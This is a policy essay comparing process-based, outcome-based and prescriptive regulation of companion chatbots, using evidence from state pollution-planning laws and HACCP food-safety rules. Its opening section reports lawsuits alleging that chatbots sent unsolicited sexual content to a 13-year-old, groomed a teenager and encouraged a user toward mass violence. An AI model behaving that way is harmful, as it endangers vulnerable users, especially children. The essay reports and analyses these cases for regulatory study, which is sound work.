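# Regulating AI companions through required safety processes rather than outcome standards

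## Companion chatbots and the ways to regulate them

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. It remembers what the user told it last week and brings it up again. Character.AI, a well-known companion chatbot product, lets users create AI characters and talk to them. People also confide in general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A companion chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users.

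Since 2025, a growing number of US states have placed legal duties on companion chatbot operators, mainly to protect children and people at risk of suicide. Most of these laws require operators to maintain a safety procedure, but few specify what the procedure must achieve. Regulators have long treated chemical plants and food processors in much the same way, and the persistent concern in those industries is that companies will write the required documents and change nothing else.

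Which products count as companions is disputed. Most of the enacted laws define them by signs of a relationship, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026): the system remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a discussion of the user's personal life or emotional well-being. In several states, the definition also requires that the system ask personal questions unprompted. Customer-service tools, business software and virtual assistants are mostly excluded. Technology companies have been heavily involved in drafting many of the state bills, as NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported, and some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots, so any safety procedures those laws require would not protect the users of exempt products.

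### Users and harms

The most recent figures on children come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026), a children's media watchdog. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds and more than a third of the 9-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. By that age, the share who have used a chatbot or companion is nearly three-quarters (Chatterjee, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

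Those numbers cover every use of a chatbot, including homework, so they greatly overstate companionship. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives a closer measure. In its autumn 2025 survey, 16% of US teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In February 2026, about one in five Americans under 30 told Pew that they get emotional support from chatbots, a higher share than among older adults (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Even 12% of teenagers is a great many people, and some of them will be in serious trouble when they turn to a chatbot.

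Lawmakers cite suicide more than any other harm. Juliana Montoya of Colorado was 13 when she began talking to Character.AI chatbots in 2023, and she died by suicide that November. NPR reported that the chat logs on her phone showed the bots introducing sexual content she had not invited. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that his parents allege groomed him sexually. Character.AI settled with both families in January 2026. Adam Raine, 16, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI. The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died in October 2025 at 36, is suing Google over his relationship with Gemini, which they say also encouraged him to commit mass violence. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children.

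State laws also address sexual content more generally, emotional dependence, eating disorders, violence towards others, and chatbots that pass themselves off as therapists. A covered harm is one that is listed in a statute and that the operator must assess or prevent. The list differs from state to state.

### Three stages at which a rule can intervene

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they target a company's planning, the actions that follow, or the results of those actions. Much of the later scholarship builds on this article.

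A **prescriptive rule** targets the acting stage by requiring a specific measure. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation. Several states, for example, now require a companion chatbot to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. An inspector can check compliance by timing the reminders, but this doesn't measure whether they help lonely users.

An **outcome standard** targets the output stage by setting a result that the firm must reach and leaving the means open. For chatbots, a legislature could in principle set a maximum rate of serious self-harm attributable to the product and let operators decide how to stay under it.

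A **process rule** applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to assess its risks, plan, act and keep records, but largely lets the firm decide what the plan contains. Scholars call this management-based regulation. The standard example for companion chatbots is a duty to keep a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and responding to it, usually by referring the user to a crisis service.

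Actual statutes mix the three types of rule. For example, a law that requires a crisis protocol, and requires the protocol to include a hotline referral, is a process rule that contains a prescriptive one.

### Harm to users and what the chatbot says

For a chatbot, "outcome" can mean either what happens to the user, such as whether a 14-year-old hurts herself, or what the chatbot says or does. Confusing the two leads to a good deal of misunderstanding. A **behaviour standard** is an outcome standard applied to what the chatbot says or does. For example, a legislature might require a chatbot to offer crisis resources in 99 of 100 test conversations in which the user expresses an intention to die. New York's ban on certain kinds of chatbot message to minors, signed in October 2026, is also a behaviour standard, but it sets no numerical threshold.

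Coglianese and Lazer allow an outcome standard to rest on a proxy for the social result, provided that the proxy tracks the result closely. For example, a regulator can project carbon dioxide emissions from the inputs to a process, without a detector on the chimney. Nobody has a comparable way to project deaths from chatbot messages. In response to the Gavalas lawsuit, Google said that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline. If that is right, he died even though the chatbot did what a simple referral standard would require.

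A behaviour standard gives up some relevance so that a regulator can observe whether it is met. This trade-off may well be worthwhile, since a chatbot that helps a teenager plan a suicide has failed whatever happens next. But the quality of the standard depends on which behaviour the drafters picked.

### When process rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer point out that any kind of rule would work if regulators had unlimited knowledge and enforcement cost nothing. The choice of rule matters because information is expensive and firms usually have more of it than regulators do. They reduce the choice to two questions about an industry.

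The best form of regulation depends on how much it costs government to measure results and how alike firms are, both to one another and over time. Where measurement costs little, an outcome standard is workable and lets each firm find its own least expensive way to comply. Where most firms run similar operations with stable technology, government can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. Where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, the regulator can write neither a sensible outcome standard nor a sensible prescriptive rule. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case there for process rules, which require each firm to look for hazards in its own operations, since it knows them. They add that managers may more readily accept rules they wrote themselves, and that firms left to experiment may find better solutions than government would.

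Companion chatbots meet the condition about variety, though less fully than the industries that Coglianese and Lazer had in mind. An app full of user-made romantic characters poses different risks from a general assistant that someone has started to rely on for emotional support. The products also change fast, because operators repeatedly replace the underlying models, and a safety method that worked on one model may fail on its successor. But the variety that Coglianese and Lazer describe comes partly from the number of sites being regulated. The US workplace safety agency's rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, while a state could plausibly read the safety plans of the largest chatbot operators one by one.

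One part of the problem, responding to a user who writes that she wants to die, is roughly the same for every operator. Coglianese and Lazer note that each component of a regulatory problem may call for its own kind of rule, so their framework allows a legislature to prescribe the first response to a suicidal message and leave the rest to the operator's plan.

Harm to users meets the condition that outcomes be hard to measure, but the chatbot's behaviour meets it less well. Suicide is rare, happens offline and has many causes, and a regulator cannot observe what would have happened without the chatbot. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar point about chemical accidents, which are already unlikely and for which no laboratory test of safe handling exists. Behaviour is easier to check because operators can keep records of conversations and outsiders can test the chatbot by posing as users. The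 main limit of such tests is that a handful of scripted exchanges may look nothing like an eight-month relationship, but transcripts are still far easier to inspect than causes of death. The textbook case for process rules is therefore strong if the aim is to reduce harm directly, but much weaker if the aim is to control the chatbot's behaviour.

Regulators can require safety processes and also set outcome standards. Coglianese and Lazer describe US meat regulation, in which plants write their own hazard plans and the government also tests for bacteria. Requiring a crisis protocol and also setting a standard for the chatbot's behaviour would have the same structure.

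### Leashes and guardrails

More than twenty years later, Coglianese applied the argument to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) describes a guardrail as a fixed barrier beside a road whose course is already known. AI has too many uses, and new ones keep appearing, so a fixed rule will tend to miss its target. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models, which fails when a model learns to discriminate by postal code. A leash allows movement, but it protects people only if someone keeps hold of it.

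In practice the leash is a process rule that would require the firm to document what its system is for and how it could fail, test it by attacking it, monitor it after release, and correct the problems it finds. Outside auditors might examine the plans. Coglianese and Crum are sceptical of outcome standards because the outcomes of concern are often too numerous, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese had asked earlier, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, how safe is safe enough. Until someone can answer that in measurable terms, regulators can't enforce an outcome standard for AI in general.

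Coglianese and Crum use suicide and social media as one of their three worked examples. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, took her life in November 2017 after Instagram, Pinterest and other platforms had recommended content about suicide and self-harm to her for months. The coroner named social media as a contributing factor, and a senior Pinterest executive reportedly admitted that the app was not safe when she used it. Coglianese and Crum accept that causation is hard to establish in any single case. They would require platforms to anticipate such harms, give users a way to report them, and respond to the reports, somewhat as US aviation authorities collect anonymous reports about dangerous pilots. They would also have the regulator ask what the algorithm's objective is, and in particular whether it is simply to maximise watch time or engagement. That question is at least as relevant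 to chatbots that people use for company.

Molly's example supports process rules less clearly than they suggest. They report that critics found the graphic material she saw inconsistent with the platforms' own content policies. If the critics were right, the companies had a written rule but did not enforce it.

Coglianese and Crum accept outcome tests for narrow uses of AI, such as an AI-assisted braking system. They also say that a fixed rule can sit alongside a process rule where a risk is well specified. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for instructions on self-harm, the law might require it to answer with information about a crisis hotline. This is a large concession in the case of companion chatbots, because it puts their most recognisable danger under a fixed rule. Process rules are left to address slower harms, such as growing dependence or a conversation that darkens over weeks,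 because no drafter can reduce these to a trigger and a response.

### The plan that changes nothing

The main objection to process rules is that a firm with weak incentives will write a plan, file it, and carry on as before. **Paper compliance** means having the required documents without changing what the firm or its product does. Supporters of process rules worry about it too. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, and Coglianese and Crum warned that firms may produce their analyses only as a formality. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese added that even firms that begin in earnest can let the work become mere routine.

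Coglianese and Lazer built a small model that shows when this will happen. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost *Cp*. If it plans, it then decides whether to carry the plan out, which brings a payoff *M*. *M* counts the firm's own benefits and costs, can be negative, and becomes known only once the planning is done. The expected penalty for not planning is *P1*. The expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing is *P2*. Both combine the size of the sanction with the chance of getting caught. The firm thus has three possible results:

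- no plan: −*P1*
- a plan left in the drawer: −*Cp* − *P2*
- a plan carried out: −*Cp* + *M*

Once the firm has written the plan, it acts on it only if *M* is greater than −*P2*. If it expects *M* to fall short, it will write the plan and shelve it whenever *Cp* + *P2* is less than *P1*. This paper compliance is the cheapest course when safety costs the firm money, plans are cheap to write, the regulator punishes a missing plan, and nobody checks whether the firm follows its plan. A legislature that raises only the fine for having no protocol makes paper compliance more attractive relative to open defiance and no less attractive relative to real change.

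If carrying out the plan pays for itself, however, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm will act on what it learns. Where neither planning nor acting pays, government has to enforce both, and Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common situation. Companion chatbots seem to involve both situations. Showing a hotline number costs an operator almost nothing and spares it bad publicity, so most operators will probably do it once somebody makes them think about it. But an operator that earns money from time spent in conversation loses some of it each time the chatbot suggests that a user log off and call a friend, so *M* may be well below zero for making the product less absorbing.

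Enforcement can also discourage a firm from looking for safety measures. A firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million expects to gain $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected gain becomes a loss of $100,000, and the firm prefers not to know. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that government can hardly enforce plans without also making the planning transparent. Regulators use process rules because the firm knows more than they do, but that knowledge also lets the firm leave an awkward hazard out of the file.

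The seventy-five lawsuits over chatbots must make safety more valuable to operators, perhaps enough to make *M* positive for some measures. But they may also discourage operators from studying harm, since plaintiffs could use an internal study showing that the product makes some users worse. We cannot tell from the model which effect is larger. It would take field evidence to learn how often firms in other industries have followed their plans, and which audits and penalties made them do so.

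### The state laws at the end of 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws. No other state had enacted one by early December 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Several of the 2026 bills were modeled on California's first law, SB 243.

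Other counts are higher because they cover more kinds of law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) also lists Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Maine's law deals only with disclosure, and Utah's with mental health chatbots. By November the tracker listed about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states during the year.

The duties that the twelve laws share fall under different kinds of rule:

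| Duty | States | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All 12 | Prescriptive |
| Keep a crisis protocol that refers users to help | All 12 | Process, with a prescribed referral |
| Protect minors from sexual content, manipulation and dependence | 10 | Mostly process ("reasonable measures") |
| Keep the chatbot from posing as a mental health professional | Several | Behaviour standard |

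Tobey and colleagues note that most of the laws make a crisis protocol a precondition for offering a chatbot in the state. Some also require the operator to publish it. The statutes set few standards for the protocol's quality. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require it to provide for escalation when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also ties the further response to clinical best practice, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thinking. The remaining laws do not refer to clinical practice. None of the shared duties sets a figure for how often the protocol must work or how many users may come to harm.

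The protections for minors are weaker than they appear, because an operator that took reasonable measures may have complied even if those measures failed. The exception is Connecticut, which forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

Two states that already had laws went further in the autumn. In September California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them, and submit to an independent audit of whether they have the required practices and follow them. In October New York instead banned a dozen "unsafe" features in conversations with under-18s, starting January 1, 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Gluck as expecting that other states could copy either approach when their legislatures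 reconvene in 2027.

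## Pollution-planning laws in US states

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, passed in 1989, requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. Other states adopted planning laws in the 1990s. Because only some states had these laws, researchers could look for the effect of planning by comparing factories' records across states.

### What the Massachusetts act requires

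The act covers "large quantity toxics users." According to MassDEP, the state's environmental regulator, these are companies that have at least ten full-time workers, operate in a listed industry (manufacturing, mining, transport, wholesale and some services), and handle enough of a listed chemical. The threshold is usually 25,000 pounds for a chemical the company manufactures or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way, for example as a cleaning solvent. It drops to 1,000 pounds for substances the state has designated as higher hazard, and to a tenth of a gram for some that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

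Every year, these companies must report how much of each chemical they used, how much became waste during production, and how much they shipped in their products. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10*, a senior manager must sign the report and certify its accuracy, and the plant must keep documents that support the figures.

The plan is a separate document, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 11* lists its contents. The plan begins with a statement of company policy. For each production unit, the company must then analyse its current and projected chemical use, waste and emissions, and evaluate the technologies, procedures and training that might reduce them. It must also list the changes it will make, with a schedule and the expected cost and saving of each. Six months before the plan is due, the company must notify all its employees and ask for their suggestions. It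 updates the plan about every two years.

A toxics use reduction planner must certify that the plan meets the state's criteria. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 12*, planners qualify by completing a course and passing an exam or through two years' relevant work experience. Those who qualify by experience alone can certify plans only for their own employer, so the certifying planner may be an employee of the plant. The state can, however, revoke a planner's certification for fraud or gross negligence.

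The planner certifies the plan's contents but has no duty to check what the plant does afterwards. MassDEP says the plan identifies the methods, "if any", that the company intends to implement, so a company that studies its options and picks none has complied. The state can penalise a company for failing to report, plan or pay its annual fee. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, the expected penalty for shelving a plan, *P2*, is zero here, so a plant will carry out its plan only if it profits from doing so.

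The public has little chance to object, because the plan stays at the plant. The regulator can ask to see it there but otherwise receives only a summary, which it makes available to the public. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Mass. Gen. Laws ch. 21I § 13*, part of the same act, set a statewide goal of halving toxic industrial byproducts between 1987 and 1997 but gave no single company a quota. The Arizona Legislature's *Pollution prevention plan; progress report; exemption* is stricter, requiring each plan to include a goal for the facility and a written commitment to implement the plan.

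### Bennear's comparison of plants

In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied the planning laws that fourteen states adopted in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide, she tested whether plants under a planning law had changed more than plants elsewhere. She measured each plant's total toxic chemical releases, its pollution prevention activities, and the number of chemicals it reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database of self-reported releases.

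Comparing changes removes the effect of many differences between states. A state full of old chemical works will have higher releases than one full of furniture makers, whatever its laws, but this doesn't matter when each plant is compared with its own past. A recession or a new federal rule doesn't distort the comparison either, as long as it affects both groups of plants equally.

Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced their releases by more pounds than other plants did, and were more likely to take up source reduction, which means preventing waste during production rather than treating it afterwards. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a survey of regulatory methods, gives her estimate as a 30 percent reduction in emissions. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe earlier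 results in which plants under these laws cut their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

However, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, the difference between the two groups had disappeared once the laws had been in force for six years. Plants covered by the laws may have returned to their old practices, or plants in other states may have caught up. If the others caught up, the planning laws brought reductions forward by a few years, which would still have kept a good deal of toxic material out of the environment.

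### Why planning could work, and why it could wear off

According to Coglianese and Lazer, companies can miss savings until the state makes them look because looking is expensive. Suppose a study of a plant's solvent use costs $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a change that would save $150,000. The expected gain is only $15,000, so a sensible manager won't commission the study. If the state requires ten such plants to do the study, on average one will find the change and adopt it without a further order. The ten plants together will have spent $200,000 to save $150,000, so the law is worth having only if the public values the reduction in pollution at more than $50,000.

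Coglianese and Lazer also mention an explanation in which managers calculate less and tend to settle for whatever works well enough until something directs their attention elsewhere. The Massachusetts act fits both explanations, since it requires each company to estimate the savings from the changes it chooses and to ask its workers for ideas.

Public exposure could also matter. Massachusetts keeps plans confidential but publishes the annual figures. MassDEP's *2021 TUR Annual Report* points readers to downloadable data going back to 1990, with only trade secrets left out. Disclosure has changed behaviour elsewhere. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* cites a study by Bennear and Olmstead of a federal rule that required water suppliers to notify customers by mail when they violated drinking water standards. The rule reduced later violations by 30 to 44 percent. But plants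 in every state had to report to the federal inventory, so that exposure alone cannot explain why plants under planning laws did better than the rest. Any extra effect would have to come from the additional figures that a state like Massachusetts collects and publishes.

If the gains came mostly from cheap fixes, it is not surprising that they ran out. Once a plant has repaired its leaking valves and wasteful rinse tank, it has fewer such fixes to find for its next plan. Coglianese and Nash, reporting on a Harvard conference about these methods, write that many participants thought the largest environmental improvements depend on heavy capital investment or a different business strategy. These participants doubted that planning requirements alone could bring about either, and suggested that government would have to mandate technologies or set stringent performance standards.

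The Massachusetts act now makes some allowance for this. A company that has completed one plan and two updates can switch to a general environmental management system, or can spend every other planning cycle on saving energy, water or materials. Plans are due every two years, so companies get this choice around the sixth year. Legislators presumably expected less benefit from repeating the same planning by then.

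Planning may also have become routine, as Coglianese warned. A manager who wrote the first plan with curiosity can easily copy most of it into the third. An environmental consultant at the Harvard conference said that companies get better results from a management system when they want to manage themselves well than when someone pressures them into it.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The most serious weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* cites research finding that misrepresentation explains part of the decline recorded in the federal inventory since its creation in 1986. Even honest reporting can mislead, because plants only have to report chemicals they use in amounts above a threshold. For example, a Massachusetts plant might use 10,500 pounds of a solvent and release 2,000 pounds of it. If the plant cut its use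 to 9,900 pounds, its releases might fall to about 1,900 pounds, but it would no longer have to report the solvent, so a reduction of about 5% could look like complete elimination in the data.

A planning law could make this distortion worse, since a plant that gets below the threshold also avoids the fee and the planning duty for that chemical. Bennear knew about the general problem. Her measure of the number of chemicals reported is directly relevant to it, and a year later, in *What do we really know* (Bennear 2008), she used Massachusetts data to estimate how much the thresholds distort conclusions drawn from such records.

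The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a plant that measures its waste carefully for the first time may discover that it has been releasing more than it thought. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* makes the related point that government monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

The public concern that led some states to pass planning laws may also have pushed companies there to cut pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) studied voluntary pollution cuts under a federal programme called 33/50 and found evidence that companies were trying to deter boycotts, influence enforcement and head off new regulation. Those pressures are probably strongest where environmental groups are strong. Comparing each plant with its own past accounts for permanent differences between states, but not for pressure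 that was growing faster in the states that passed laws. The effect faded after six years, which slightly strengthens the case that the laws caused it, because there is no obvious reason why rising environmental concern would have stopped mattering then.

Federal policy was changing at the same time. Congress passed the Pollution Prevention Act in 1990, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that the Act had a significant effect on toxic releases. The 33/50 programme ran from 1991 to 1995, but it targeted only 17 of the more than 650 chemicals in the inventory (Sam 2009). Since these policies applied nationwide, they would distort Bennear's comparison only if they had a greater effect in the fourteen states than elsewhere.

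Any reductions are also hard to attribute to planning alone. Massachusetts charges companies an annual fee that depends partly on how many listed chemicals they use above the thresholds, and it offers them free, confidential advice on site. A plant might drop a chemical to lower its fee, or because a state adviser showed it how. State laws also differ, as the Arizona example shows, so an average across fourteen of them does not isolate the effect of planning without a duty to act.

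Other research gives mixed support. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, and found strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases. The other studies that Coglianese and Nash describe are less encouraging. Companies whose customers required them to adopt an environmental management system reported improvements in energy use, recycling and spills, but no significant difference on other measures. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements happened before the programme began. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved under a federal clean-up initiative, but Ray and Segerson attributed much of the improvement to enforcement.

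The planning laws probably reduced releases for some years. The increase in source reduction makes it less likely that the whole effect was an artifact of reporting, although plants also self-reported their source reduction. The 30 percent figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

### Safety and profit in companion chatbots

The planning laws had an economic advantage that companion chatbot laws only partly share. A plant has usually paid for the toxic chemicals it discards and may have to pay again to dispose of them, so it can save money by using less of them to make the same product. With a companion chatbot, the long, absorbing conversations that may harm users are also the product, so asking the operator to make them less absorbing is more like asking a factory to sell fewer goods than asking it to reduce waste.

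How much an operator would lose by weakening users' attachment depends on how it charges. An operator that sells advertising or charges by the message earns more from each extra hour of conversation. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra hour adds to the operator's computing costs, so a user who talks all night may be less profitable than one who visits twice a week. But the heavier user is probably also less likely to cancel, so even an operator that relies on subscriptions has some reason to avoid measures that weaken attachment.

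Harming customers threatens a chatbot operator's business less reliably than it threatens a food processor's. Coglianese and Lazer write that food processors would not survive for long if people knew that their products caused illness. A customer who gets food poisoning stays away, whereas a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot comes back more often. The harms that threaten an operator's business are those that reach a court or a newspaper, such as a teenager's suicide or sexual messages to a child. Preventing these harms is roughly in the operator's financial interest, so a duty to plan could work as it seems to have worked in factories, by making someone look for problems that are worth fixing. Preventing dependence mostly conflicts with that interest. A lonely man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends is unlikely to sue, and the operator would lose some of his business by helping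 him.

The pollution evidence also comes from laws that require more demanding planning than most companion laws do. A Massachusetts factory has to analyse each production unit, evaluate alternatives and estimate costs and savings. Most companion laws require a crisis protocol, which an operator can write without considering alternatives. If the pollution laws worked because they forced factories to search for alternatives, requiring a protocol alone should achieve less. The risk assessments that California began to require in 2026 are closer to the Massachusetts planning requirements.

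Repeated planning may suit chatbots better than factories in one respect. A plant with stable machinery eventually runs out of cheap improvements, but a chatbot operator that has replaced its model since the last risk assessment might find as much to fix in its third assessment as in its first.

A larger difficulty is that AI companions have no unit of measurement as useful as the factories' pounds of a named chemical. That unit was imperfect, but it let Massachusetts publish comparable figures and Bennear look for an effect. An operator could count the conversations in which a user mentions suicide and report how often the chatbot offered help, but that count would have the same flaw as the federal inventory, only worse. If the operator's detection software misses half of the users in crisis, the operator will report half as many crises and may appear to run the safer product. To find out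 which chatbot is safer, a state would have to test the products itself, as the US government does with meat.

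## Hazard-control plans in food safety

Under US meat regulation, each plant writes a hazard plan and the government also tests the product. The pollution-planning laws had no such test. Seafood and juice companies write the same kind of plan, but the government checks their work differently, so comparing the three industries gives some idea of what a product test adds.

The plans follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which requires a company to work out where in its process food could become dangerous and to control those points. The method goes back to the early US space programme, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required it for seafood in 1995 and for juice in 2001. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required it for meat and poultry in 1996. Federal meat inspectors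 had long relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which does little to detect bacteria.

### A hazard plan for apple juice

In 1996, juice containing the dangerous bacterium E. coli O157:H7 caused an outbreak of illness. The company that made it pleaded guilty to breaking federal food safety laws and agreed to pay a record $1.5 million fine, as Buzby and Crutchfield recount. Outbreaks like this one led to FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), the juice rule. A company that makes apple juice might follow the method like this:

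1. It lists the hazards at every stage after the apples arrive. Apples that fell to the ground may carry E. coli from animal droppings, rotten ones may contain a mould toxin, and a worn machine may shed bits of metal.
2. It finds the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For E. coli, this is the pasteuriser.
3. It sets a limit for each point. For example, the juice must stay at 71°C or above for at least six seconds.
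4. It monitors the limit, perhaps with a thermometer that records the temperature continuously.
5. It decides in advance what to do if the temperature drops. Workers might hold back the underheated juice, heat it again, and then find and repair the fault.
6. It verifies the plan by checking the thermometer's accuracy and confirming that the chosen time and temperature kill enough bacteria.
7. It keeps records of all this for inspectors to read.

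The company watches the temperature because testing bottles is a poor way to find a rare contaminant. If one bottle in 10,000 contains E. coli, a company that tests 100 bottles will miss the problem 99% of the time. A thermometer reading covers every bottle, but it protects customers only if the limit is right and somebody acts when the temperature drops below it.

Coglianese and Lazer note that HACCP rules let companies choose their own limits and technologies. US regulators don't approve the plans in advance, although they can later find a plan inadequate. Canada requires fish processors to get their plans approved in advance. Advance approval is practical for a regulator with enough staff.

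The juice rule leaves companies less freedom because it adds an outcome standard for the treatment. The treatment must cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000, a "5-log reduction" that FDA (1998) proposed and the final rule kept. Juice that started with 1,000 dangerous bacteria per litre would end up with one per 100 litres. Companies can use heat, ultraviolet light or any other method that achieves this.

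### What inspectors check

USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) keeps inspectors at every meat and poultry plant. The 1996 rule also had FSIS test the finished product and set a maximum share of samples that could contain Salmonella, based on the national average for that product. If a plant failed three consecutive sets of tests, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors. The plant would then have to stop selling meat, because selling uninspected meat is illegal.

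Requiring three failures protected plants from bad luck. If a plant that barely meets the standard has a one-in-five chance of failing any one set of tests, it would fail three in a row less than 1% of the time. A plant with a serious problem would probably fail all three.

Product tests could not replace the plans. Coglianese and Lazer explain that inspectors can test only a limited number of samples, and that companies sometimes have to ship fresh meat before laboratory results come back. The tests help show whether the plans prevent contamination as intended.

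FDA had far fewer inspectors for seafood. They visited each processor about once a year and examined its plan, its records and a single product line. In about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork. FDA does test some seafood, and its *Seafood Product Inspection and Sampling Program* (2026) covers both inspections and samples. But the seafood rule has no equivalent of the Salmonella standard, under which a series of failed tests could shut a plant.

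### Evidence from meat, seafood and juice

After the meat rule took effect, the share of samples with Salmonella fell from the baseline by between about 10% and 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria also fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer report both figures and caution that neither controls for other possible causes. The rule covered the whole industry within a few years, so no unregulated plants were left for comparison. A deadly E. coli outbreak in 1993 had also given meat companies good reason to improve even without the rule.

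Salmonella fell even though many of the plans seem to have been poor. USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations of the HACCP rule in 44 of them, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. These were fewer than 1% of all plants, and USDA may have chosen ones it was already worried about. But its inspectors could not catch bad plans elsewhere, because they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing every plan could take up to five more years.

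Plants may have cleaned up because of the tests, regardless of the state of their paperwork. An incomplete plan may also be much better than none. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, or how much of the decline would have happened without the rule.

The seafood evidence is more discouraging. Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Was It Something I Ate?*, used FDA inspection records to study whether inspections made processors comply with the new HACCP requirements and the older sanitation standards. The threat of an inspection made processors more likely to meet the sanitation standards, but not the HACCP requirements. The 2005 version of the study describes the HACCP result more cautiously, as not statistically significant, so a small effect remains possible.

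An annual visit probably works better for sanitation because an inspector can see a dirty work surface immediately, whereas finding a hazard that the company left out of its plan takes expertise and time. FDA also seems to have targeted its inspections less effectively than it could have. Alberini and colleagues found some evidence that it inspected riskier products more, but none that it singled out companies with a history of violations. In the 2005 version of their paper, they found that companies tended to remain compliant or non-compliant from one inspection to the next, so past violations would have helped FDA choose which companies to inspect.

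The study found that complying with HACCP did not improve a processor's compliance with the sanitation standards, although FDA had expected good plans and good sanitation to go together. This is about as close as the food evidence comes to directly measuring paper compliance, but it doesn't show whether the plans prevented illness in some other way. FDA's own data were somewhat more encouraging, as sanitary practices improved after the seafood rule took effect. Three years in, though, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The National Academies, a scientific advisory body, say the rule was harder to implement because small firms make up most of the industry.

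The evidence of a health benefit is strongest for the juice rule. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used federal data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. The rule took effect for larger companies in January 2002 and for the smallest in January 2004, so the data cover several years before and after. Using the same kind of comparison as Bennear's study of factories, they estimate that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year.

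That range understates the uncertainty. Outbreaks are rare and vary greatly in size, so one or two large ones could shift the estimate considerably. The estimate is still stronger evidence than the uncontrolled figures for Salmonella, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the same rule required the 100,000-fold reduction in microbes. A company that bought a pasteuriser to meet that requirement would have made its juice safer even if it had copied the rest of its plan from a template.

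A plan may do little to control some hazards. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, gives the example of raw oysters. Processors have no control point at which they can remove the contamination, and illnesses from oysters had nearly doubled by 2011 despite the seafood rule. The rise may have had other causes, such as warmer water, in which some of the bacteria multiply. The underlying point still seems right, because identifying a hazard in a plan does not control it.

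### Supreme Beef v. USDA

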